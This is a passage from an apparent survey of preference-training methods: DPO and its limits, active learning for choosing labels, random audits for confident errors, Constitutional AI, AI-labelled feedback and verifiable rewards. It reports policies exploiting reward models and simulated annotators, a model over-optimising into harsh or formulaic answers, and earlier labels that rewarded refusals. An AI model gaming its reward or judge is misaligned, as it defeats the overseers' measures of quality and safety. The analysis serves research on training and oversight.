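Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on exact wording. An explicit reward model calculates its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, so training can raise it for one wording and lower it for another that means the same thing.

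In a small experiment, researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit rewards to favour agreement. Both ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit reward models still made no mistakes, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, so they nearly always favoured disagreement. Safety tests of implicit rewards should therefore include reworded and translated versions of the harmful answers, since good results on the original wording may not carry over.

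Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had earlier found a smaller gap. The two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate on data like the training set. On other datasets the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, although the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. This seems to conflict with the table, where the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues' other datasets were largely chat, question answering and summaries, so the ranking of the two methods may depend on how the new data differ from the training data.

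Even an accurate implicit reward is a poor guide to what the policy will write. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model never produced a correct route. An answer can have a high log-ratio and still be extremely improbable if the starting model almost never gave it. A policy could also rank harmful answers below harmless ones and still write them too often. Testers therefore have to read the policy's own answers as well, as they do after RLHF.

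An implicit reward is also a poor independent check on its own policy, because it is high for exactly those answers that training has made more probable, including any harmful ones. A separate reward model trained on the same labels may also score those harmful answers highly, but it can differ. Deng and colleagues compared implicit reward margins with those from a separate reward model on UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation. Many pairs had a clearly positive margin on one measure and a clearly negative one on the other. This does not show which measure was right, but a person can use such disagreements to choose which pairs to look at.

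### Answers missing from the data

The proof that DPO and RLHF share a solution does not fully carry over to practice, because the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the labelled data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The labels compare only A and B, and they imply that A should become three times as probable as B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 15% and 40% fits these labels, and so does one that gives them 15%, 5% and 80%. The DPO loss is the same for both. If C is a harmful answer that nobody labelled, nothing in the DPO loss directly discourages the second policy.

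In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that a policy that minimises the loss on the answers in the data can behave arbitrarily on the rest. RLHF partly protects against this because it calculates the drift penalty on the policy's own answers. A policy that gave answer C 80% of the time would keep producing it during training, and would be penalised each time for having moved so far from the original 20%.

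*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes the same difference in terms of coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the answers that matter. Offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. The paper also proposes a hybrid that trains on the fixed pairs with a DPO-style loss but calculates the drift penalty on newly sampled answers. These answers need no labels, so the hybrid closes part of the gap without more work for annotators.

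DPO can also shift probability from both labelled answers to other answers. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1 in the earlier example. With −1 and −4, however, both answers are less probable than before training, including the one the annotator chose. Researchers call this likelihood displacement and often observe it after DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to similarity between answers, because lowering the probability of a rejected answer can also lower that of a chosen answer with a similar meaning.

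Weak answers in the data cause a different problem. If two answers to a medical question both overlook a dangerous drug interaction and an annotator picks the clearer one, the label is right, but DPO learns only to prefer clear answers that overlook the interaction. In Kim and colleagues' simplified analysis, an answer that appears in no pair keeps its old probability after a training step, however good it is. Real models generalise more, and in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments an answer similar to the chosen one also became more probable. Even so, they found that training worked better when the pairs included good answers more often. RLHF might do better in the medical case if the policy wrote an answer that mentioned the interaction, because the reward model could then score it. But the reward model would have learned from the same weak pairs, and over-optimisation is most likely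 on unfamiliar answers.

Weak coverage often comes from outdated pairs. If an older model wrote the answers, annotators may have compared mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, while the policy's new mistakes are missing from the data. Rafailov and colleagues had a related problem with Anthropic's dialogues because they did not have the model that wrote the answers. They first fine-tuned their own starting model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the data. This reduces the mismatch at the start of training, but it can't add labels for answers the policy writes later.

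Online variants of DPO deal with this by training in rounds. In each round, people or a model label new answers from the current policy. In the version Kim and colleagues describe, the newly trained policy becomes the starting model for the next round. Lin and colleagues tested a similar procedure on a 2-billion-parameter model and measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the model's answers above GPT-4's own. Ordinary DPO raised this win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used to label them.

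Online DPO loses part of the simplicity that made DPO attractive, because developers again have to sample answers during training and get new labels for every round. If those labels come from a reward model, as in Lin and colleagues' better run, developers again need the component that DPO was supposed to remove. Each round is still easier to run because DPO replaces the reinforcement learning algorithm.

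### DPO's place in current training

Recent descriptions of model training treat DPO as one stage among several. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small language model, describes a short DPO run after a long stage in which the model learns from a larger one. Reinforcement learning follows, interleaved with more training on selected examples. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a similar sequence for modern language models in general, with fine-tuning on good answers followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. As an example of a reinforcement learning algorithm, it gives group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of the algorithm used for InstructGPT that needs less compute.

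Image generation has moved the same way. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026 and found that developers had settled on combining DPO and GRPO in the last part of training.

This suggests that DPO has joined reinforcement learning in the standard recipe without replacing it. The evidence is thin for the largest language models, since Limite 1B is small, *WildTrace* summarises common practice, and the ten reports concern images. A DPO stage also doesn't show how much human judgement went into a model. Rafailov and colleagues used the DPO loss to train their dialogue model on people's choices, but Zephyr was trained with the same loss on GPT-4's ratings, so anyone assessing the human contribution has to find out who labelled the pairs.

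## How active learning chooses which examples people label

DPO simplifies training but needs as many labels as RLHF. Active learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing examples that will each teach the model more. If a reward model already predicts, correctly and with 99% confidence, that annotators will prefer a polite answer to an insult, another label confirming this changes almost nothing. Skipping such labels saves the most money when each label is expensive, for example when doctors judge medical answers. But people also read fewer of the model's outputs, and the model's own scores determine which ones they read.

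### The labelling loop

Active learning usually repeats the same few steps:

1. The developer collects a pool of unlabelled examples, such as prompts with two answers each.
2. The current model gives every example a score that estimates how useful its label would be.
3. A selection rule picks a batch of examples, usually those with the highest scores.
4. Annotators label the batch.
5. The developer retrains the model on all the labels so far and goes back to the pool with new scores.

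The loop ends when the labelling budget runs out. The standard baseline for active learning is choosing examples at random, which requires no scoring and takes almost no compute.

### Selection rules

Uncertainty sampling picks the examples whose labels the model is least able to predict. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) describes three measures. Least confidence is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. The margin is the gap between the two most likely labels, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account and is highest when they are equal. With two possible labels the three measures rank examples identically, but with more labels they can disagree. Suppose a model sorts outputs into harmless, borderline and harmful:

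| Output | Harmless | Borderline | Harmful | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

Least confidence ranks outputs A and B equally, the margin rule picks A first, and the entropy rule picks B first. A developer looking for harm would probably want B labelled first, because it has a 25% chance of being harmful.

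Other rules estimate how much information a label would add. If the model gives one answer in a pair a probability p of winning, a simple approximation is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, used this measure to pair items in a simulated tournament of 100 items with hidden quality scores. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the usual combination of random pairs and a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to beat it. The simulation involved no people or language models, and ranking a fixed list is easier than learning to score new answers.

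Labelling an even pair can also be a waste. If two answers are equally good, annotators choose between them nearly at random, and more labels won't make the next one predictable. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (2023) separates this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not yet learned. Disagreement among several models helps distinguish the two. If ten models all give the first answer a 50% chance, the pair is probably a real tie. If five of them give it 90% and the other five 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which five are wrong. The variance of the predictions is 0 for the tie and 0.16 for the split.

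Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that rules for choosing pairs should consider whether the uncertainty leaves the better answer in doubt, as well as how large it is. Suppose a model estimates that the reward difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair, and between −0.2 and 0.3 for another. The first estimate is much less precise, but the same answer is better throughout its range. A label for the second pair helps more because it could settle which answer is better. In their experiments, methods built on this idea needed fewer labels than existing ones. However, their goal was to order every pair correctly, and misordering two nearly equal answers usually does less harm than misordering two very different ones.

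All these rules can fill a batch with near-copies. A model that is uncertain about one question on drug doses will also be uncertain about fifty rewordings of it, and labelling one might remove most of that uncertainty. Diversity rules spread the batch over different kinds of example, for instance by grouping similar ones and taking a few from each group. Developers usually combine diversity with uncertainty, because a varied batch can still consist mostly of examples the model gets right.

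### One algorithm in full

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, fitted the loop to DPO. One of their tasks was to summarise Reddit posts, using a model with 805 million parameters and a pool of about 20,600 prompts. Each round had six steps:

1. Draw 2,048 prompts at random from the pool.
2. Have the current policy write two summaries for each prompt.
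3. Compute the implicit reward of both summaries and take the absolute difference.
4. Keep the 128 pairs with the largest differences.
5. Have GPT-4 label the better summary in each pair, and add these labels to the earlier ones.
6. Reset the policy to the starting model and train it with DPO on all the labels so far, for 70 passes through the data.

Four rounds used 512 labels. With r̂ as the implicit reward, which is β times an answer's log-ratio, the score for a pair is

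$$\big|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big|$$

Muldrew and colleagues select the pairs with the largest differences, which are the ones on which the policy is most confident. Ordinary uncertainty sampling does the opposite. They wanted to find pairs that the policy orders wrongly with high confidence, because the DPO loss updates the policy most strongly on those. They set β to 0.2, so log-ratios of +3 and −2 give a scaled difference of 1.0, and the policy predicts with probability 0.73 that GPT-4 will choose the first summary. If GPT-4 chooses the second, the update has a weight of 0.73. If it chooses the first, the weight is 0.27. A near-tie has a weight of about 0.5 whichever summary GPT-4 chooses.

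By this measure alone, the policy learns more from confident pairs than from near-ties only if it gets over half of the confident pairs wrong. That is most likely early in training, before it has learned much about GPT-4's preferences. Wide gaps in quality may also help because very different answers make clearer examples. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) select pairs with large predicted gaps for this reason. They report that, with as little as one-sixth of the labels, their results are at least as good as those from fixed datasets.

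Muldrew and colleagues also tested selecting prompts by the entropy of the policy's answers, estimated from eight samples per prompt. A combined version ranked 8,192 prompts by entropy, kept the top 2,048, and then chose 128 pairs by reward difference. The other task was to complete movie reviews in a positive tone. The table gives win rates, averaged over nine runs and judged by GPT-4, against the starting model's reviews and human-written summaries.

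| Task and labels used | Random | Entropy | Reward difference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

After the first 128 labels, there was no clear difference between the rules. In that round the policy is identical to the starting model, so every implicit reward is zero and the reward differences contain no information. Selection helped most shortly after that round. On reviews, choosing by reward difference with 256 labels did nearly as well as random choice with 512, which reached 84%. An analysis of the chosen pairs confirmed that the policy had ordered many of them wrongly with high confidence.

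GPT-4 provided every label, so the experiment measured how quickly a small model learned GPT-4's preferences. The researchers had considered the cheaper GPT-3.5, but when they asked it twice about the same 50 pairs, it repeated its choice only about 60% of the time.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found that choosing the pairs with the widest gaps in implicit reward worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random choice on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They think this rule helps while the implicit rewards are still poor but fails once the rewards improve, because the pairs with the widest gaps are then mostly ones the policy already orders correctly. Comparing studies is also difficult because *CoAct* (2026) describes the same rule the other way round, as picking the pairs with the lowest certainty, so two papers that report results for "preference certainty" may have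 tested opposite rules.

ActiveDPO replaces the reward difference with

$$\big\lVert \nabla \hat r(x,y_1) - \nabla \hat r(x,y_2) \big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

The gradient ∇r̂ describes how the model's parameters would have to change to raise an answer's implicit reward, so the difference between two answers' gradients describes what the model could learn from a label on that pair. V records the pairs already chosen and lowers the score for differences they covered. Suppose V is 10 for differences in length and 1 for differences in accuracy. A new pair whose gradients differ by 1 scores 1/√10, or about 0.32, if the difference is only in length, and 1 if it is only in accuracy. The researchers compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and scaled them all to the same size so that answer length would not determine which pairs were chosen.

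Each round selected 50 of 3,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on human preferences labelled them. ActiveDPO produced answers with higher average rewards than random choice or Muldrew and colleagues' rule on three models and two datasets, although the methods differed less on larger models. The same reward model graded the answers. In a separate experiment, Lin, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained each on three sets of preference pairs. One set gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. Labels chosen for one model may therefore suit its successor badly, which reduces the saving from reusing them.

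### Expert labels at Google Ads

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, applied active learning to the safety task of finding ads that break Google's policies. Their example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ordinary ad traffic. A language model with little or no task-specific training first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. The process then groups similar ads within each label. If a clickbait group overlaps a benign group, the model is probably confusing the two, so experts label the most similar pairs of ads with opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to label, the process prioritizes those that cover more of the range of ads.

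A random part of the expert labels goes into a test set, and the rest are used to fine-tune the model. The fine-tuned model relabels the ads for the next round. The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another, or when it no longer improves. In the experiments, all the models stopped improving after five or six rounds, before they reached that level of agreement.

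Krause and Chang compared the results with those of models fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. The selected sets contained about 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples. The table shows each model's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Model and task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | .36 | .56 |
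| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | .23 | .38 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | .24 | .25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | .13 | .13 |

The larger model improved considerably but stayed far below the experts' agreement with one another (.81 on the easier task and .78 on the harder one). The smaller model barely improved, but it did equally well with only a tiny fraction of the labels. The 10,000 in the title comes from larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

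The gain cannot be credited to selection alone, because the annotators changed too. Crowd workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of only .59 on the easier task and .41 on the harder. The share of policy-breaking ads also rose, from about 5% in the crowd data to about 40% in the selected sets. To isolate the effect of selection, experts would have to label some ads chosen in another way. A random sample would be little use, since 450 ads would contain fewer than five examples of clickbait. But a simpler rule, such as taking half the ads from those the first model had flagged, might have worked nearly as well as the clustering. Krause and Chang acknowledge that the experts were important, and report that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when label quality is above a kappa of .8.

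### Tenfold savings at Google DeepMind

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used active learning as part of a new version of RLHF. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The "human" was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair it computed a Bradley-Terry probability and then drew a choice at random with that probability. The researchers compared four methods:

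| Method | Answers that receive a label | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting model | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The most informative two of the 16 | After every 64 labels |

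Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Part of this gain comes from online updates, which mean that people keep labelling the kind of answers the policy currently gives.

Another part comes from what the researchers call an affirmative nudge, a small constant added to the training signal. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Their training signal for an answer is p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that it beats the other answer. If p is 0.7 and the constant is 0.05, for example, the nudge raises the signal for the better answer from +0.20 to +0.25 and the signal for the worse one from −0.20 to −0.15. Training then reinforces good answers slightly more than it discourages bad ones, and the collapse no longer occurs. Using a lower learning rate or an earlier version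 of the policy also prevented the collapse, but gave worse results.

Active learning chooses which answers people compare. The reward model has 100 small extra networks, which start from different random values and so make somewhat different predictions. Sixteen answers to a prompt can form 120 pairs, and the algorithm picks the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The algorithm chooses only among answers, not prompts, so every prompt still requires a label.

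Asghari and colleagues plot the methods as separate curves but do not report how much each change contributed to the tenfold gain. Online RLHF already includes the nudge, so comparing it with information-directed exploration gives the best measure of what active selection adds. Information-directed exploration did better in that comparison, but the tenfold gain comes from all the changes together, measured against offline RLHF, the weakest of the four methods.

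They also tried a simpler method, online training without a reward model. It did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was "not competitive" with their online method. A reward model can score many answers that nobody has labelled, which may be why using one gives better results from the same number of labels. Developers who remove the reward model to simplify training, for example by using DPO, may therefore need more labels to reach the same result.

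The paper's largest claim is that a million labels could do the work of a billion, a gain of 1,000. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The offline runs stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000. It is also very sensitive to b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the new method's b has to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If it were 1.8 times, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

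Even the tenfold result depends on the simulated annotator, which also graded the finished models. A policy that exploited the simulator's mistakes would have scored well, much as policies exploited the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Real annotators might also find the chosen pairs harder to judge than random ones and make more mistakes on them.

### A negative result

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent advantage for active selection over random choice in online DPO. Their selection rule, like Muldrew and colleagues' combined version, ranked prompts by entropy and then picked pairs with large implicit reward differences. They compared the two methods on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using the same number of labels for each. Every label came from a reward model or an LLM judge, and the trained models had 1.7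 to 7 billion parameters.

With GPT-5 as both labeller and judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. With GPT-5-mini, random selection also did better on harmlessness for all three smaller models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 85.1% with random selection and 66.4% with active selection. With Skywork, a strong open reward model, the two methods' results were mostly close. Each cycle of selection and training took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long.

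A model can have a high win rate even when training has seriously damaged it, so the researchers also tested the models on seven standard benchmarks. In one run on harmlessness, Gemma-2B's answers got shorter until all 16 sampled answers were empty, while its win rate according to the Beaver reward model rose above 70%.

Gemma-2B on harmlessness was also the main exception to the negative result. With Beaver, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 percentage points after random selection but rose by 0.06 points after active selection. With DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, it fell by 12.35 points after random selection and 0.39 points after active selection. These are averages of only three runs. The standard deviation for random selection with Beaver was 15.90 points, about what would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two were unharmed. Active selection seems to have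 avoided occasional collapses here, but on general instructions with DeBERTa it badly damaged Llama-3.2-3B in at least one run, while random selection was stable.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection strategy and did not use human annotators. They acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. The cost comparison also depends on who supplies the labels. Three extra minutes on one graphics processor matter when an automatic judge labels pairs almost for free, but they would cost little compared with paying doctors to label a batch.

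### Why the studies disagree

The Google Ads study dealt with rare cases. If fewer than one ad in a hundred is clickbait, random sampling wastes nearly all the expert labels on obviously benign ads, so almost any method that finds more clickbait will help. Preference pairs are different because every pair has a label to learn from. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

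The DeepMind result and the negative result also use different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold gain against offline RLHF, and Melikidze and colleagues measured their sixfold saving against fixed datasets. Oh and colleagues used a random baseline that already collected labels on the current policy's answers, one of the main advantages that offline RLHF lacks. A method can therefore save many labels compared with offline training but few or none compared with random choice in online training.

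Studies disagree on whether active selection can beat random choice once training is online. Asghari and colleagues found that it could, while Oh and colleagues found that it generally couldn't. The most likely explanation is that they used different selection rules. Variation among 100 predictions points to comparisons the reward model has not yet learned, whereas a large implicit reward difference may belong to a pair the policy already orders correctly, as Lin, Verma and colleagues suggested for Llama-2. The DeepMind system also had a separate reward model and a larger policy, which may have contributed. For now, a developer should test any selection rule against random choice on the current policy's answers before relying on it to reduce the number of labels needed.

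### Confident errors

For safety, a selection rule also has to find harmful outputs that the model wrongly treats as safe. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls a model's confident mistakes unknown unknowns, and argues that active learning cannot discover them because the model's confidence gives no sign of the error. They often arise when the training data leave out some kind of example. For instance, an image classifier trained without any images of white dogs may confidently label one as a cat.

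Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful, and can afford 500 human labels. A safety classifier gives uncertain scores to 50 of the harmful outputs and marks the other 150 as harmless with high confidence.

| How the developer spends 500 labels | Harmful outputs found | Confident errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| On the 500 most uncertain outputs | At most 50 | 0 |
| On 500 random outputs | About 10 | 7 or 8 |

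Uncertainty sampling finds up to five times as many harmful outputs as random sampling, and its labels will probably improve the classifier more on borderline cases. But the developer may conclude that there were only about 50 harmful outputs and that all of them have been dealt with, when another 150 have passed as safe. The random sample contains few harmful outputs, but it shows how common they are. Ten in 500 is 2%, which suggests about 200 in the whole set.

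Retraining might help find some of the 150. If they resemble the uncertain cases, the new labels could make the classifier less confident about them, and a later round would select them. This is much less likely if they are a different kind of output, such as harmful advice in a language with hardly any labels. *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020) gives an example in which uncertainty sampling found one boundary between two classes and kept refining it. It would have selected examples from a region with no labels only after using up all the others.

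The other selection rules do not reliably solve the problem. Muldrew and colleagues' rule targets confident errors, but only errors in how two answers are ranked. If both answers are harmful, the reward difference does not reveal it. In the example, choosing the classifier's most confident outputs would not help much either. About 9,500 outputs are outside the uncertain group and 150 of them are errors, so labelling 500 would find about eight errors if they were spread evenly, and fewer if the classifier were more often right when more confident. Disagreement among models works only if some of them detect the problem. The 100 small networks in the DeepMind system all use the same internal representation as input and are trained on the same labels, so they could easily miss the same problems.

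The Google Ads process has this weakness in its tests as well as its training. Experts saw only ads near a boundary between clickbait and benign groups, and both the training and test labels came from those ads. If the model had confidently marked a new kind of clickbait as benign, and nothing similar had a clickbait label, no expert would have seen it, and the reported kappas would have been the same however many such ads there were.

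### Reserving labels for random checks

A developer can guard against this by using part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen outputs. In the example, suppose 400 labels go to the most uncertain outputs, which include all 50 uncertain harmful ones, and 100 go to a random sample of the remaining 9,600. On average, the sample will contain one or two of the 150 confident errors, and it has a 79% chance of containing at least one. Splitting the labels evenly, with 250 for random outputs, raises that chance to 98% but leaves fewer labels for the uncertain cases.

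One confident error may be enough to start a more focused search. Suppose all 150 harmful outputs are among 600 outputs in one language, so a quarter of the outputs in that language are harmful. If an annotator notices the language of the first error, labelling another 60 outputs in that language would find about 15 more. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* proposes automating this approach with an algorithm that tries different groups of similar examples and moves the remaining labels towards groups where people have found errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) proposes another way to search for confident errors with a limited number of labels. Both methods need a person, or some other source of correct labels, to recognise the errors.

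Random checks need not reduce accuracy much. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) tested a rule that picks examples at random but gives uncertain ones a higher chance. The rule was almost as accurate as always picking the most uncertain examples, and could be more accurate when the initial labels were badly chosen. It is still unlikely to select errors that the model makes confidently. A separate random sample gives every output the same chance of being selected, so it also provides an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The developer should keep at least some of these labels out of training and use them as a test set.

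The size of the reserve determines how rare an error developers can expect to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error, they need a random sample of roughly 3 divided by the error's frequency, which is 300 labels for an error in 1% of outputs and 3,000 for one in 0.1%. A clean sample of 100 outputs is therefore weak evidence of safety, since up to 3% of all outputs could still be harmful. To find very rare but severe harms, developers have to search deliberately as well as checking at random, for example with prompts written to provoke those harms.

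## Replacing annotators with models and automatic checks

Most of the active learning experiments used a model in place of annotators, mainly to keep the research affordable. Developers also replace annotators when they train models for release. They can have a model judge answers by written principles, have a model label preference pairs directly, or have a program check answers against tests and known solutions. With all of these methods, people no longer label individual answers, but human judgement still enters earlier in the process.

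### Principles in place of harm labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a model at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. They started from a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. The first stage had five steps:

1. Give the helpful model a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
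2. Ask the model to criticise its own answer according to a principle drawn at random.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. In the wifi example, the first answer recommended a hacking app, and the revision warned that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy.
4. Repeat the criticism and revision with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

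The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a model compares the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both along with a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label, so a label can be 0.7 rather than 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, fitted one reward model to all of them, and trained the policy on its scores.

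Annotators who compared the finished models rated the model trained on AI harm labels as more harmless than models trained on human harm labels, and about as helpful. But the comparison somewhat favours the AI labels. When Anthropic collected the older human labels, it asked annotators to choose the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded a refusal to engage. In the new tests, it told annotators to prefer answers that explained the objection, so they judged the models trained on human labels by a standard those labels did not reflect.

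Human judgement about harm now came through the principles, which the researchers say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and through a few worked examples that showed the models how to criticise and compare. People also had to notice when the principles had bad effects. With too much training, the model over-optimised against its own labels and became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The researchers reduced this problem partly by rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers.

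### Labels straight from a model

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared human and AI labels with everything else held equal, which that experiment had not done. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had the largest version of the company's PaLM 2 model label them again. For two of the three tasks, the model first wrote out its reasoning about both answers. It then chose "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability of each. They repeated this with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the results.

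They fitted one reward model to the AI labels and another to the human labels, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. People judged the results:

| Verdict of human evaluators | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
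| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful answers. Neither rate was clearly different from chance, but the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant.

These results are surprising because the AI labels matched the human ones fairly poorly. With its best instructions, the judge agreed with annotators on 78% of summary pairs and about 70% of dialogue pairs. The 78% overstates agreement on summaries in general, because the researchers kept only pairs on which annotators were confident. On every task, reward models trained on AI labels were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting new human labels than those trained on human labels, yet the policies trained with them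 did as well or better. Agreement with annotators is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful labels will be in training.

In a second version, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had a small judge model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Each score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave them, so an even split between 7 and 8 counted as 7.5. People preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a version with a reward model fitted to the small judge's labels, or 56% after adjusting for length. One likely reason is that a reward model fitted to early answers becomes outdated as the policy changes.

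With direct AI feedback, human judgement enters through the labelling instructions and through the text and instructions used to train the judge model. It is harder to inspect in this form than when it is written as a list of 16 principles. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge can pass its biases on to the policy, and they still regard trained human experts as the gold standard for labels in medicine, law and employment.

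### Tests and known answers

Developers have since extended AI feedback beyond preference pairs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, they now also train models on tasks without a checkable answer by having LLM judges score responses against written criteria. With a verifiable reward, a program checks the answer, so no judge is needed.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how this works. For a maths question, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. A second reward encourages the right format. The policy answers each question 16 times, and the GRPO algorithm turns the rewards into a training signal for each answer:

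$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with these rewards alone, without human demonstrations. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploited them in long training runs.

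Many tasks can't be checked automatically. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so for the final R1 model, annotators rewrote some of it in a more natural style. Another model imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek went back to reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train the helpfulness model. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model being trained to exploit them.

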